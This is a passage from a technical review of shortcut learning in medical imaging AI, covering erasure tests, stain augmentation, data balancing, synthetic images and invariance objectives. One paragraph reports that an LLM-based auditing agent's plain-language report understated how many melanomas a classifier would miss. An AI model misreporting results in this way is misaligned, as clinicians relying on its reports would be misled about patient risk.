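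The dermatology model, which detected acne, encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between the age encoding and the missed cases. They suggest that the gap could have other causes, such as acne looking different in some groups or differences in label quality. But the correlation for acne (0.18) is almost as large as the one for effusion in the original data (0.22), which did reach the usual threshold for significance, so a weak age shortcut for acne is still possible.

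ShorT can detect a shortcut, but it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. Because it requires retraining a model many times, it evaluates a training method rather than a single finished model. Forcing a backbone to discard information about age can also damage the features it uses to detect disease. Networks trained to detect effusion were slightly fairer but less accurate when they encoded less age information, and some of the gain in fairness may come from the loss of accuracy. This is less of a concern for enlarged hearts, where there was no such trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

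### Erasing age and sex, then matching the patients

Many hospitals will use a foundation model whose backbone they cannot retrain many times. They can instead erase an attribute from the model's features and check whether diagnosis gets worse. In the two-feature example from the first section, erasing sex would remove x₁ − x₂ and leave the disease score x₁ + x₂ unchanged. This would correctly show that the score does not rely on sex, even though a probe can predict sex from the features.

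A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and ageing changes the disc too. If erasing age lowers accuracy, the classifier may have been treating old eyes as diseased, which would be a shortcut, or the erasure may also have removed signs of glaucoma that resemble ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap. A shortcut helps only while age predicts the diagnosis, whereas an overlap should remain among patients of the same age. Sharma's matched erasure test uses this difference.

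1. Train a simple disease classifier on the frozen features and record its AUROC on patients it has not seen.
2. Find the sex direction by subtracting the average features of one sex from those of the other, and the age direction by subtracting the average for patients under 60 from the average for those of 60 and over.
3. Remove both directions from every patient's features, retrain the classifier and record the loss of AUROC.
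4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age is within two years, and repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone.
5. Reassign age and sex at random among the paired patients, erase the resulting meaningless directions and record that loss as well.
6. Subtract the average loss in step 5, over 20 reassignments, from the loss in step 4. Repeat with 20 different sets of pairs.

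Step 5 is needed because removing any two directions can reduce accuracy. For one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex from an early layer lowered accuracy on age-matched patients by 0.023, but erasing random directions lowered it by 0.024. Without the control, the 0.023 drop would have looked like a large overlap.

Sharma applied the test to six models on glaucoma in two collections of eye photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and on effusion and enlarged hearts in the NIH X-rays. When all patients were included, erasure lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations. The table shows the PAPILA results and the four cases in which accuracy still clearly fell after matching on age.

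| Disease and data | Model | Loss, all patients | Loss beyond the control, matched on age | Same, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | 0.057 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | DINOv2 (large) | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | Dual-IFM | 0.032 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.022 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
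| Enlarged heart, NIH | DINOv2 (base) | 0.026 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | DINOv2 (large) | 0.023 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |

PAPILA's healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, so age predicts the diagnosis there. The loss of up to 0.09 disappeared once Sharma matched 79 pairs on age. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned some real signs of the disease alongside the age shortcut.

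The last four rows show how an incomplete match can mislead. Matching on age alone left a small loss in nearly every set of pairs, and an auditor would have concluded that ageing and the disease share visible features. Matching on sex as well removed the loss, so the classifiers had been using sex.

### How far to trust the matched test

A test that never finds an overlap is useful only if it could find one, so Sharma constructed cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients for ODIR-5K widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years and almost doubled RETFound's ordinary erasure loss, from 0.030 to 0.058. In age-matched pairs, the loss beyond the control stayed about the same (0.006 and 0.005), as expected when only the confounding has changed.

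Next, Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease made an image look older to the classifier. The test detected this overlap in both eye photographs and X-rays. Sharma also ran the test on a pure age shortcut with no overlap. It wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2 and none of six with RETFound. The false overlaps were as large as 0.005, which Sharma treats as the smallest effect the test can resolve. Every loss that remained after matching on both age and sex was far below that.

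The planted overlaps also show that the test can miss much of an overlap's effect. In the eye photographs, the larger planted overlap raised the ordinary erasure loss by about 0.10 but the matched result by only 0.008, because the retrained classifier rebuilt most of the erased signal from other features. If real overlaps behave the same way, the test would miss one large enough to explain the whole 0.022 loss on ODIR-5K. In the X-rays, the test detected nearly half of the planted loss, so the conclusion that the models used age and sex as shortcuts is firmer there.

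The resolution may also be too optimistic for PAPILA, because Sharma estimated it on ODIR-5K, which has four times as many pairs. In one check on PAPILA that used another layer of DINOv2, the 95% interval for the matched result ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029. The data rule out an overlap as large as the original 0.09, but a small overlap is still possible.

Erasing a direction also does not delete the attribute. After erasure, linear probes could no longer predict whether a patient was 60 or over, but a small neural network could. On RETFound's features for ODIR-5K, the network's AUROC was 0.722 before erasure and 0.715 after. It was 0.721 after LEACE, a method with a mathematical guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear models, so a linear probe's failure to predict the attribute is poor evidence that erasure has worked.

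Erasure can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Achara and colleagues removed the sex direction from their deliberately biased networks and saw no effect on performance, although the networks clearly relied on patients' sex.

The results of auditing a frozen model may not hold after further training. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, the model's AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A hospital can calculate this correlation without access to the model's features, because it needs only the scores, ages and diagnoses. The correlation can show that the scores depend on age, but not whether the cause is a shortcut or an overlap.

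### What one hospital's data cannot show

If a hospital scans everyone on the same machine, an audit will give the scanner a utility of zero and a probe will have no scanner differences to predict. The model may still depend on how that machine renders tissue, but this will show only when the model is given images from another machine. An image generator trained on the hospital's own X-rays cannot supply such images, because its training data includes none from other scanners.

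When the attribute and the diagnosis always coincide, as in the early COVID-19 collections, the data contain no patients who share the attribute but differ in diagnosis. Researchers then cannot match patients on the attribute or test the model on exceptions to the pattern.

Between these extremes, a test can show that a model uses age but not whether doing so will be appropriate elsewhere, because images and labels alone do not reveal whether age is linked to the label through biology or through how patients were recruited. Sharma's pairs also differ in characteristics that were not matched, including the device. If older patients were X-rayed more often on a portable machine, some of the model's apparent reliance on age could be reliance on the machine.

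Developers can try to imitate the conditions at other hospitals. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built a system in which language models choose plausible changes, such as different lighting or compression, and apply them to a model's test images. When they audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier for use with smartphone photographs, modest changes in brightness lowered the share of melanomas it caught from 59% to 47%. The system's plain-language report put the expected misses at one in three melanomas, although at 47% the classifier would miss more than half.

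Such a simulation tests only the changes in its catalogue. Sensitivity to brightness is also not necessarily a shortcut, since brightness may not predict cancer in the training data. Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, with off-centre lesions, uneven lighting and cluttered backgrounds. Its AUROC fell by more than 15%. The simulation had correctly predicted which conditions would reduce the classifier's performance, but the researchers needed the outside photographs to measure by how much.

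## Can changing the images or the training data remove a shortcut?

Developers can often remove a shortcut by changing the images or the training data if they know what the shortcut is and can vary it without altering the signs of disease. Stain colour on pathology slides nearly meets both conditions, and randomising it during training has raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points at a hospital not included in the training data. Shortcuts based on race, sex or age are harder to remove because developers can't get an X-ray of the same patient as a member of another group, the way a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines.

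### Standardising the stain or randomising it

Stain normalisation makes slides from different laboratories look as if one laboratory had stained them all. It relies on the Beer–Lambert law, which links the colour of a pixel to the amount of dye in the tissue. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, writes it as

I = I₀ exp(−Wh).

Here I is the red, green and blue light that passes through the tissue, and I₀ is the light that enters it. The two numbers in h are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, and W gives how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. Normalisation has four steps.

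1. Take the negative logarithm of I/I₀, which gives the absorption at each pixel.
2. Estimate W from the image, usually with a technique called the Macenko method.
3. Solve for h, the amounts of the two dyes at each pixel.
4. Replace W with the values from a reference slide, usually rescale h to match that slide too, and convert the result back into colours.

Stain augmentation also separates the dyes, but then randomly changes their amounts. Gao and colleagues used a version in which W is a fixed table. The software multiplies the dye amounts by a random number between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, adds another between −σ and σ, and converts the result back into colours. It draws new numbers throughout training, so the network trains on the same cells in many shades. The new hospital's slides need no processing.

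In the earlier example, a colour score is 40 in normal patches and 60 in tumour patches, so a threshold of 50 separates them. If augmentation adds a random number between −30 and 30 to each score, normal patches range from 10 to 70 and tumour patches from 30 to 90. No threshold now classifies more than two thirds of patches correctly, so the network has to learn what tumour cells look like to do better. A new hospital whose stain adds 30 points to every score will then cause far fewer errors.

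Augmentation usually transfers better than normalisation. Tellez and colleagues reached this conclusion in a comparison cited by Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2021) in *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation*. One likely reason is that normalisation has to work on every new slide. Hong notes that it can introduce artefacts and that the result depends on the reference slide. W is also hard to estimate from a patch that contains mostly one dye, such as a patch full of lymphocytes. Rescaling the dye amounts patch by patch could erase a real difference between lymphocytes and cancer cells.

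Normalisation also leaves small differences that a network can learn, so Howard and colleagues could still identify hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Random changes in colour can mask the small colour differences, but not differences in sharpness or compression. Still, normalisation sometimes works well. Aguilar and colleagues used it to recover most of the AUROC lost at a held-out hospital.

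### Scores on Camelyon17-WILDS

Gao and colleagues compared stain augmentation with other training methods on this benchmark in 2023, using 20 runs of each. Networks trained without augmentation averaged 65.2% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of the other methods, a set of general-purpose image changes called RandAugment, reached 75.3%, and stain augmentation reached 90.5%. Judging from the reported standard errors, the standard deviation between runs fell from about 12 points to 4. Accuracy at the training hospitals also rose, from 89.3% to 96.7%.

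Hong's comparison used the same type of network, with five runs per method.

| Training method | Accuracy at the test hospital, ± spread between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.9% ± 11.3 |
| Macenko normalisation | 78.0% ± 14.7 |
| Random stain changes, weak (σ = 0.05) | 80.4% ± 6.6 |
| Random stain changes, strong (σ = 0.2) | 88.4% ± 7.3 |
| Worst-case stain changes | 93.9% ± 1.6 |
| Worst-case changes in general colour, contrast and sharpness | 56.4% ± 7.1 |

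Hong's own method scored best. It trains on the most damaging stain instead of a random one. For each batch of patches, it adjusts the dyes' colours and amounts in five small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's penalty, then trains the network on the altered patches. With five runs per method, its 5.5-point lead over strong random changes could be chance, but its much smaller spread between runs probably isn't. This consistency matters because a hospital usually gets one trained network rather than an average of several. The last row suggests that worst-case training helps only if the changes resemble real differences in staining.

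Hong also gives a way to choose how large the changes should be, which developers otherwise have to guess. The method measures how much staining varies across 1,000 training images and sets the limits near the extremes of that variation. These limits allowed the direction that represents a dye's colour to shift by up to 20 degrees, and the amount of dye to range from almost zero to almost double.

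The paper presents this as a statistical guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that each stain parameter of a new hospital will fall within its limit. But the theorem assumes that the new images come from the same population as the 1,000 measured ones, which came from only three hospitals. A fourth hospital with an unusual staining protocol could fall outside the limits, no matter how many images the developer measures from the first three. The method's success at the test hospital is better evidence that it works than the guarantee is.

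### Signs of disease that also vary between hospitals

Randomising everything that differs between hospitals can destroy useful information. In Camelyon17-WILDS, for example, the training hospitals differ in cancer stage, which affects how the tumour looks. An augmentation that made patches from all three hospitals indistinguishable would have to alter the tumour cells as well as the stain, whereas stain augmentation does not change the shape of the cells.

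Gao and colleagues worked out the cost in the linear model described earlier, where three hospitals are too few to separate real signs from accidental ones. Randomising every attribute that varies between hospitals gives an expected excess error at a new hospital of

τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²).

This is the earlier lower bound for standard training without its factor of (1 − D/p), where D is the number of training hospitals and p the number of varying attributes. Adding hospitals therefore never reduces the error, even when there are hundreds, because the augmentation has removed signs the model needs. If the augmentation randomises only the spurious attributes, the excess error eventually falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. Randomising everything can beat standard training when data are scarce, as it did in simulations with 5,000 images and few hospitals.

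The direct test of this idea used wildlife photographs and bird recordings, not tumours. Pasting an animal onto a random background helps a network ignore the individual camera, but it also removes the habitat, which is a good clue to the species. Random backgrounds still raised the score from 30.2 without augmentation to 34.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100 that weights all species equally), and backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5. For bird calls, the corresponding scores were 27.8, 33.7 and 37.8.

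The nearest comparison on Camelyon17-WILDS is a method that blends same-class patches from different hospitals. It scored 73.6%, well below stain augmentation, but blending also distorts cells in ways unrelated to cancer stage. Yamashita and colleagues replaced the colour, contrast and texture of tissue images with those of randomly chosen paintings. They report state-of-the-art results on this benchmark and on predicting a genetic subtype of bowel cancer. Large shapes apparently carry enough information for those two tasks, but the method would be risky for a diagnosis that depends on fine texture inside the cell nucleus.

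### Fine-tuning an encoder on different stains and scanners

Networks that start from a strong pretrained model gain less from stain augmentation. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with this augmentation, accuracy at the test hospital rose from 96.0% to 97.1%. But many developers use a pathology encoder with frozen weights, so the hospital signature stays in the features. Fine-tuning the encoder once, before building classifiers on it, could reduce this signature for every later task.

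In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Waiv, a company that develops such models, fine-tuned ten of them. Their average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 across three collections, but the lymph-node collection is the only one for which the paper states that fine-tuning used no data from its hospitals. For those five hospitals, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.81. UNI2-h reached 0.90, while the older Phikon reached only 0.24.

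Fine-tuning did not reduce average performance on the other benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. A few models scored slightly lower on individual benchmarks. The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the method, because Waiv's preprint had no method section as of September 2026, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

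That second study, published in November 2026, provides independent support and describes its method in full. It comes from Sophont, another company that builds pathology models. The team used 91 scans of a block of 46 human tissue types, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Software had aligned the scans, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. The team trained on 50 scans and tested on the other 41, each of which had a stain or scanner that was left out of training.

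1. Choose two of the 50 training scans, and 900 tissue locations.
2. Take a tile from the first scan and compare its features with those of all 900 tiles from the second.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the tile showing the same location becomes more similar and the other 899 become less similar.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder can't find the match by recognising either one and has to use the tissue. The team trained only added components, equal in size to less than 5% of each encoder's weights, and the best versions appeared after just 100 to 200 training steps.

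The index rose for all seven encoders, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to decide which version of each encoder to keep. A cleaner test used the 41 held-out scans, although their tissue locations were the same as in training. The encoders' success rate at finding a matching tile among 256 on a different scanner rose from 75–98% to over 99%. Across different stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

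Average AUROC over 38 classification tasks in another tumour collection also rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038, but calibration worsened for four of the seven. On a task built from TCGA, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The encoders may have stopped using the hospital as a shortcut, which should lower their scores because hospital and cancer type are tightly linked in TCGA. They may also have lost useful information about the tissue. Testing them with each hospital confined to one fold could help distinguish these explanations, because a hospital shortcut would then bring little benefit.

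The index counts which patches are neighbours in feature space, and both studies acknowledge that this does not directly measure diagnostic performance. A higher index therefore does not prove that diagnoses will be more accurate at a new hospital. Even at an index of 0.9, one in ten of the informative neighbours shares the hospital instead of the biology, and a classifier can still learn from the remaining hospital signal if the hospital predicts the label. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated. But nobody had tuned those encoders to raise the index, and the relationship could be weaker once developers select for it.

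### Balancing the patients

Developers can also choose training patients so that the suspected attribute no longer predicts the disease. Several experiments described earlier show that this works for a known attribute. Networks trained to detect pneumonia did better in Indiana when the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, and photoacoustic classifiers stopped relying on the device once it was unrelated to disease.

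Balancing disease prevalence between hospitals can mean discarding much of the data. In the first section's example, hospital A has 30 diseased and 70 healthy patients, and hospital B has 3 and 97. To bring A's prevalence down to 3%, a developer would have to discard 28 of its 30 diseased patients. Raising B's prevalence to 30% by discarding healthy patients would leave only ten of its 100 patients. The developer could instead keep everyone and count each of B's three diseased patients about 14 times. The hospital would then no longer predict disease, but the network would depend heavily on three people and might memorise them.

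Balancing can also make the predicted probabilities wrong. A network trained with 30% prevalence at both hospitals would give a patient with the finding a 63% probability of disease. The correct figure at B is 11%, so the network would need to be recalibrated for B.

Collecting data from more patients avoids discarding existing data, but the new patients have to break the correlation between the disease and the hospital, scanner or demographic group. Adding an ordinary sample from another hospital can instead create a shortcut, as Compton and colleagues found when they pooled X-ray collections.

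Simple resampling has had modest effects on demographic gaps. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) found that showing a network more images from the under-represented sex slightly narrowed the gap in detecting skin cancer. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) compared several corrections for chest X-rays, including training on equal-sized groups and training a separate network for each group, and found that none was best on every measure and for every group.

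### Distorting chest X-rays to hide race

Since nobody knows which features reveal race on an X-ray, Wang and colleagues distorted the whole image. They randomly rotated it by up to 90 degrees, slanted it, shrank it and applied a fisheye effect. When networks were trained and tested on the distorted images, their average AUROC for recognising race fell from about 0.95 to 0.78. The AUROC for sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986, and the AUROC for disease detection fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724. The features of disease models trained on distorted images also contained less demographic information, as measured by a probe.

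The effect on errors was much smaller. Across ten findings, the racial gap in error rate fell from 0.055 to 0.052. The 95% confidence interval for both figures was about 0.01 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The gap between men and women fell from 0.027 to 0.021, but sex remained almost as easy to recognise as before, so hiding sex probably does not explain the drop. These results come from patients in the same collection as the training data.

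Wang and colleagues also averaged a trained model's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image, which a hospital could try without retraining the model. This lowered the racial gap to 0.047, again with a wide interval. But it widened the racial gap in precision (the share of positive results that are correct) from 0.044 to 0.060.

### Synthetic patients

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in small steps. Developers can use one to generate images of patients who are rare in the real data. Ktena and colleagues trained diffusion models on images labelled with the diagnosis and, in some cases, the hospital or the patient's sex. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

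Their chest X-ray test was properly external because they trained both the generator and the classifier on CheXpert and tested on 17,723 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Average AUROC for five conditions rose by a relative 5.2%, and the difference in AUROC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. They could measure the difference between racial groups only on CheXpert, where it shrank by 31.7%, because the NIH images have no race labels.

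The generator for these X-rays apparently received the diagnosis but not the patient's sex, so balancing the sexes probably did not narrow the gap. More varied training images may instead have helped the networks learn the diseases better. A smaller difference in AUROC also doesn't guarantee a smaller difference in missed disease, because the number of missed cases also depends on the decision threshold.

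For skin images, the researchers limited the under-represented sex to 100 training images. Adding synthetic images improved detection of high-risk conditions by 27.3% in-distribution and by 63.5% on Australian photographs. However, the generator had been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, so the Australian result was not an external test. On Camelyon17 patches, colour augmentation already targets the main problem, and adding synthetic images to it improved accuracy at the test hospital by only 3.2% in relative terms.

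Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report larger improvements. They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each disease label. As they increased the synthetic share of the training data from 0% to 100%, the racial gap in AUROC fell from 0.062 to 0.010 and the gap between men and women fell from 0.030 to 0.003. Adding the synthetic images to the real ones also raised one model's AUROC on the NIH collection from 0.792 to 0.858. But that model had trained on images from all three real collections used for testing, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform at a new hospital. Only about 10% of the synthetic images specified the patient's demographics, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having equal numbers of images for each disease.

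### Attributes that nobody balanced

Balancing a data set on one attribute doesn't remove shortcuts based on others. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of men and women among both sick and healthy patients, but 75% of the sick patients were scanned on a portable machine, compared with 25% of the healthy ones. Ranking patients by scanner type alone still gives an AUROC of 0.75. The network may rely on scanner type more than it did before balancing, because sex no longer helps it predict disease.

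Balancing every attribute at once quickly becomes impossible. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups, two beam directions, three scanners and five hospitals make 960 combinations, and each needs patients with and without the disease. Many combinations will be empty even in a large collection. Some attributes are also missing from many patients' records, as race is in CheXpert, and others were never recorded. Networks still learned to use stain colour in Camelyon17-WILDS, even though its hospitals are perfectly balanced.

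Synthetic images can fill in combinations missing from the real data, but they can also reproduce links the developer hasn't noticed. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the real data have a chest drain, images generated from a prompt for a collapsed lung will tend to include a drain too, even if the developer balances men and women. Rehman and colleagues' text prompts can mention medical devices, so a developer who suspects the drain is a shortcut could try requesting images without one. Their generator handled general requests for devices well but was inconsistent when a prompt specified a pacemaker's position.

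## Can the training objective or the finished model be changed to ignore a shortcut?

Developers can change the training objective, or adjust a model after training, so that the model relies less on a known shortcut. Both approaches have worked in experiments with one strong shortcut that the researchers had labelled in every training image. On Camelyon17-WILDS, however, three well-known changes to the objective did no better than standard training. Several of these methods try to stop the model from using any information that identifies the hospital, which can add errors when the disease is more common at one hospital than at another.

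### Four changes to the training objective

Most alternatives to standard training minimise

average penalty + λ × (a measure of how much the features depend on the hospital).

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy on the training data to give up to reduce the model's dependence on the shortcut. These methods require each training image to be labeled with its hospital or patient group.

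CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when the network's last-layer features differ between hospitals, either in their average values or in how they vary together. If one hospital's slides give higher values on some feature, training pushes the network to rescale or drop that feature.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to find features for which the same final classifier is best at every hospital. If pale tissue suggests tumour at one hospital and normal tissue at another, the best weight for paleness is positive at the first and negative at the second, so IRM penalises the network for using paleness.

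IRM is a poor fit when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. In the two-hospital example from the first section, a patient with the finding has a 63% probability of disease at hospital A and 11% at B, so a rule that predicts best at both has to use the hospital as well as the finding. IRM's extra term would therefore not penalize the model for using this shortcut.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) adds a second classifier that tries to predict the hospital from the features. Müller and Berens write its objective as

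penalty for disease − λ × penalty for hospital.

Training adjusts the hospital classifier's weights to reduce its penalty, and the backbone's weights to increase that penalty. If the backbone's training succeeds, even the best hospital classifier can do no better than chance.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average penalty in the training objective with the penalty for whichever group currently does worst. The groups can be hospitals, or combinations such as "collapsed lung without a chest drain". The method does not try to hide any information from the model.

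### Early results on Camelyon17-WILDS

The team that built Camelyon17-WILDS tested three of these methods in 2021, with ten runs each.

| Training method | Accuracy at the test hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 |

CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. IRM's deficit is about two standard errors, and Group DRO's could easily be due to chance.

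The benchmark's three training hospitals give these methods little useful information. Standard networks already do well at all three, so focusing on the worst one reveals little about a fifth hospital. Features that match across the three can still differ at another hospital, and matching them may remove useful signs that vary with cancer stage. On a dataset of online comments in the same collection, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, but the groups in that test data also appeared in the training data.

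These scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) found that all the methods it compared performed similarly on Camelyon17 once properly tuned. Stain augmentation and better pretraining have since brought much larger gains.

### Splitting the features in two

Disentanglement splits the backbone's features into two parts, z₁ and z₂, to keep information about the shortcut separate from information about the disease. One classifier predicts the disease from z₁, another predicts the shortcut attribute from z₂, and an added loss term penalises any statistical dependence between the two parts. After training, the hospital uses only z₁ and the disease classifier.

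Müller and Berens compared three ways of measuring that dependence. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the parts are independent. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and estimating it requires training an extra network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ.

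The researchers tested the methods on handwritten digits, on pleural effusion in CheXpert with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and on retinal scans. The retinal task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. In each training set, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images. They then tested the networks on balanced data and on data where the shortcut was wrong 95% of the time.

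They also tried rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations during training. To remove a 95% link completely, each rare image has to appear about 19 times as often as a common one.

| Method | Effusion, balanced test (AUROC) | Effusion, reversed test (AUROC) | Sex identified from the disease features | Training time for effusion | Drusen, reversed test (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min | 0.74 |
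| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 min | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 min | 0.82 |
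| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 min | 0.93 |

On chest X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to predict from the disease features, but it raised the reversed score only from 0.84 to 0.85, far less than the variation between training runs. On retinal scans, it raised the score from 0.90 to 0.98 and made results vary much less between runs.

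Distance correlation did little for effusion without rebalancing, probably because sex and effusion agreed in 95% of training images. Features that predict effusion well are then bound to be correlated with features that predict sex well, so penalizing that correlation conflicts with learning to detect effusion. Adversarial training has the same problem. But mutual information worked well without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

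MMD's poor results are easier to explain. The benchmark's formula compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, and these can be identical even if one part is a copy of the other. Something close to this happened on the retinal scans with rebalancing, where the filter could be identified from either part with 96% accuracy. Müller and Berens suggest instead that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

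On the digits, no method clearly improved on standard training until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of images, but on chest X-rays, several helped when it matched in 70% to 85%.

The benchmark tested only one shortcut, which the researchers knew in advance, and z₁ and z₂ contained only two numbers each. *MIMM-X* (Fay et al., 2025) extends the mutual-information approach to several shortcuts at once. In one chest X-ray experiment, Fay et al. planted a link between effusion and sex and also controlled for two attributes that might be naturally linked to effusion. Every extra attribute has to be recorded for the training images, so the method can't remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

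### Why hiding the hospital can add errors

Suppose 30% of patients at hospital A and 3% at hospital B have the disease. If training removes every difference between the features from the two hospitals, any rule applied to those features will flag the same share of patients at both. This property is called demographic parity.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved what it costs. A model's error rate at a hospital is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who are ill. For example, a model that flags 10% of patients when 30% are ill must miss at least 20% of all patients. Therefore

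error at A + error at B ≥ |0.30 − q| + |q − 0.03| ≥ 0.27.

Suppose 30% of patients at hospital A and 3% at hospital B have a disease, and a model must flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags 3%, it misses at least 27 sick patients for every 100 patients at A. If it flags 30%, it raises at least 27 false alarms for every 100 patients at B. A better network or more data can't prevent these errors, because even a perfect classifier would break the requirement by flagging 30% at A and 3% at B.

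The original model, which uses both the finding and the hospital, has lower total error than this. At a 50% threshold, it is wrong for 20% of patients at A and 3% at B, a total of 23 points, although it achieves the 3% by flagging nobody at B.

The real finding also helps identify the hospital, because more patients are ill at A than at B. It is present in 38 of every 100 patients at A and about 22 of every 100 at B. A hospital classifier can use that difference, so adversarial training will push the network to suppress the sign a doctor would look for.

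The same objection applies to patient attributes. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) give the example of breast cancer, which a model should not diagnose equally often in men and women. They also show that the problem gets worse as a model predicts more diseases. If many diseases differ in prevalence between two groups, a patient's group can be guessed fairly well from correct diagnoses alone.

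Petersen and colleagues point out that hiding an attribute can require a network to treat similar patients differently. If the disease looks different in two groups, the network can only make the groups' features match overall by giving similar images from the two groups dissimilar features. They distinguish hiding an attribute from not relying on it, which means that the model's output stays the same when only the attribute changes. A model that doesn't rely on the attribute can still make different predictions for the two groups when the disease differs between them.

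### Matching patients with the same diagnosis

The features can instead be matched separately among diseased and healthy patients. Written as probabilities, the two requirements for features z, hospital h and diagnosis y are:

- unconditional: p(z | h) = p(z)
- conditional on the diagnosis: p(z | y, h) = p(z | y)

In the two-hospital example, the finding is present in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. If the hospital classifier compares only patients with the same diagnosis, the finding does not help it identify the hospital, so training does not push the network to discard the finding. The scanner's traces still help the classifier identify the hospital, so training still pushes the network to discard them.

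In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) turned this into a version of adversarial training with two hospital classifiers, one for diseased patients and one for healthy patients. They proved that perfectly matching the features within each group guarantees equalized odds. If diseased patients have the same distribution of features at both hospitals, any rule based on those features will flag the same share of them at each, and the same is true for healthy patients. The 27-point bound no longer applies because the model may now flag different shares of all patients at the two hospitals.

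Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of matching in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, using the equalized-odds gap, the difference in error rates between demographic groups. On census data used to predict income, unconditional matching lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Conditional matching lowered AUROC to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08. But on data about crime in American communities, both kinds widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

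They report that experiments on two CheXpert diagnoses also support their argument. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information. This may explain why earlier studies reported benefits from hiding it, since a failed attempt can still constrain the network in a mild, general way without the harm a successful one would do.

Conditional matching also has an advantage when a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, because features matched within each diagnosis stay matched, unlike features matched overall. Parikh and colleagues' proof requires images of patients with a given diagnosis to look the same as before, so it doesn't cover a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner or stain.

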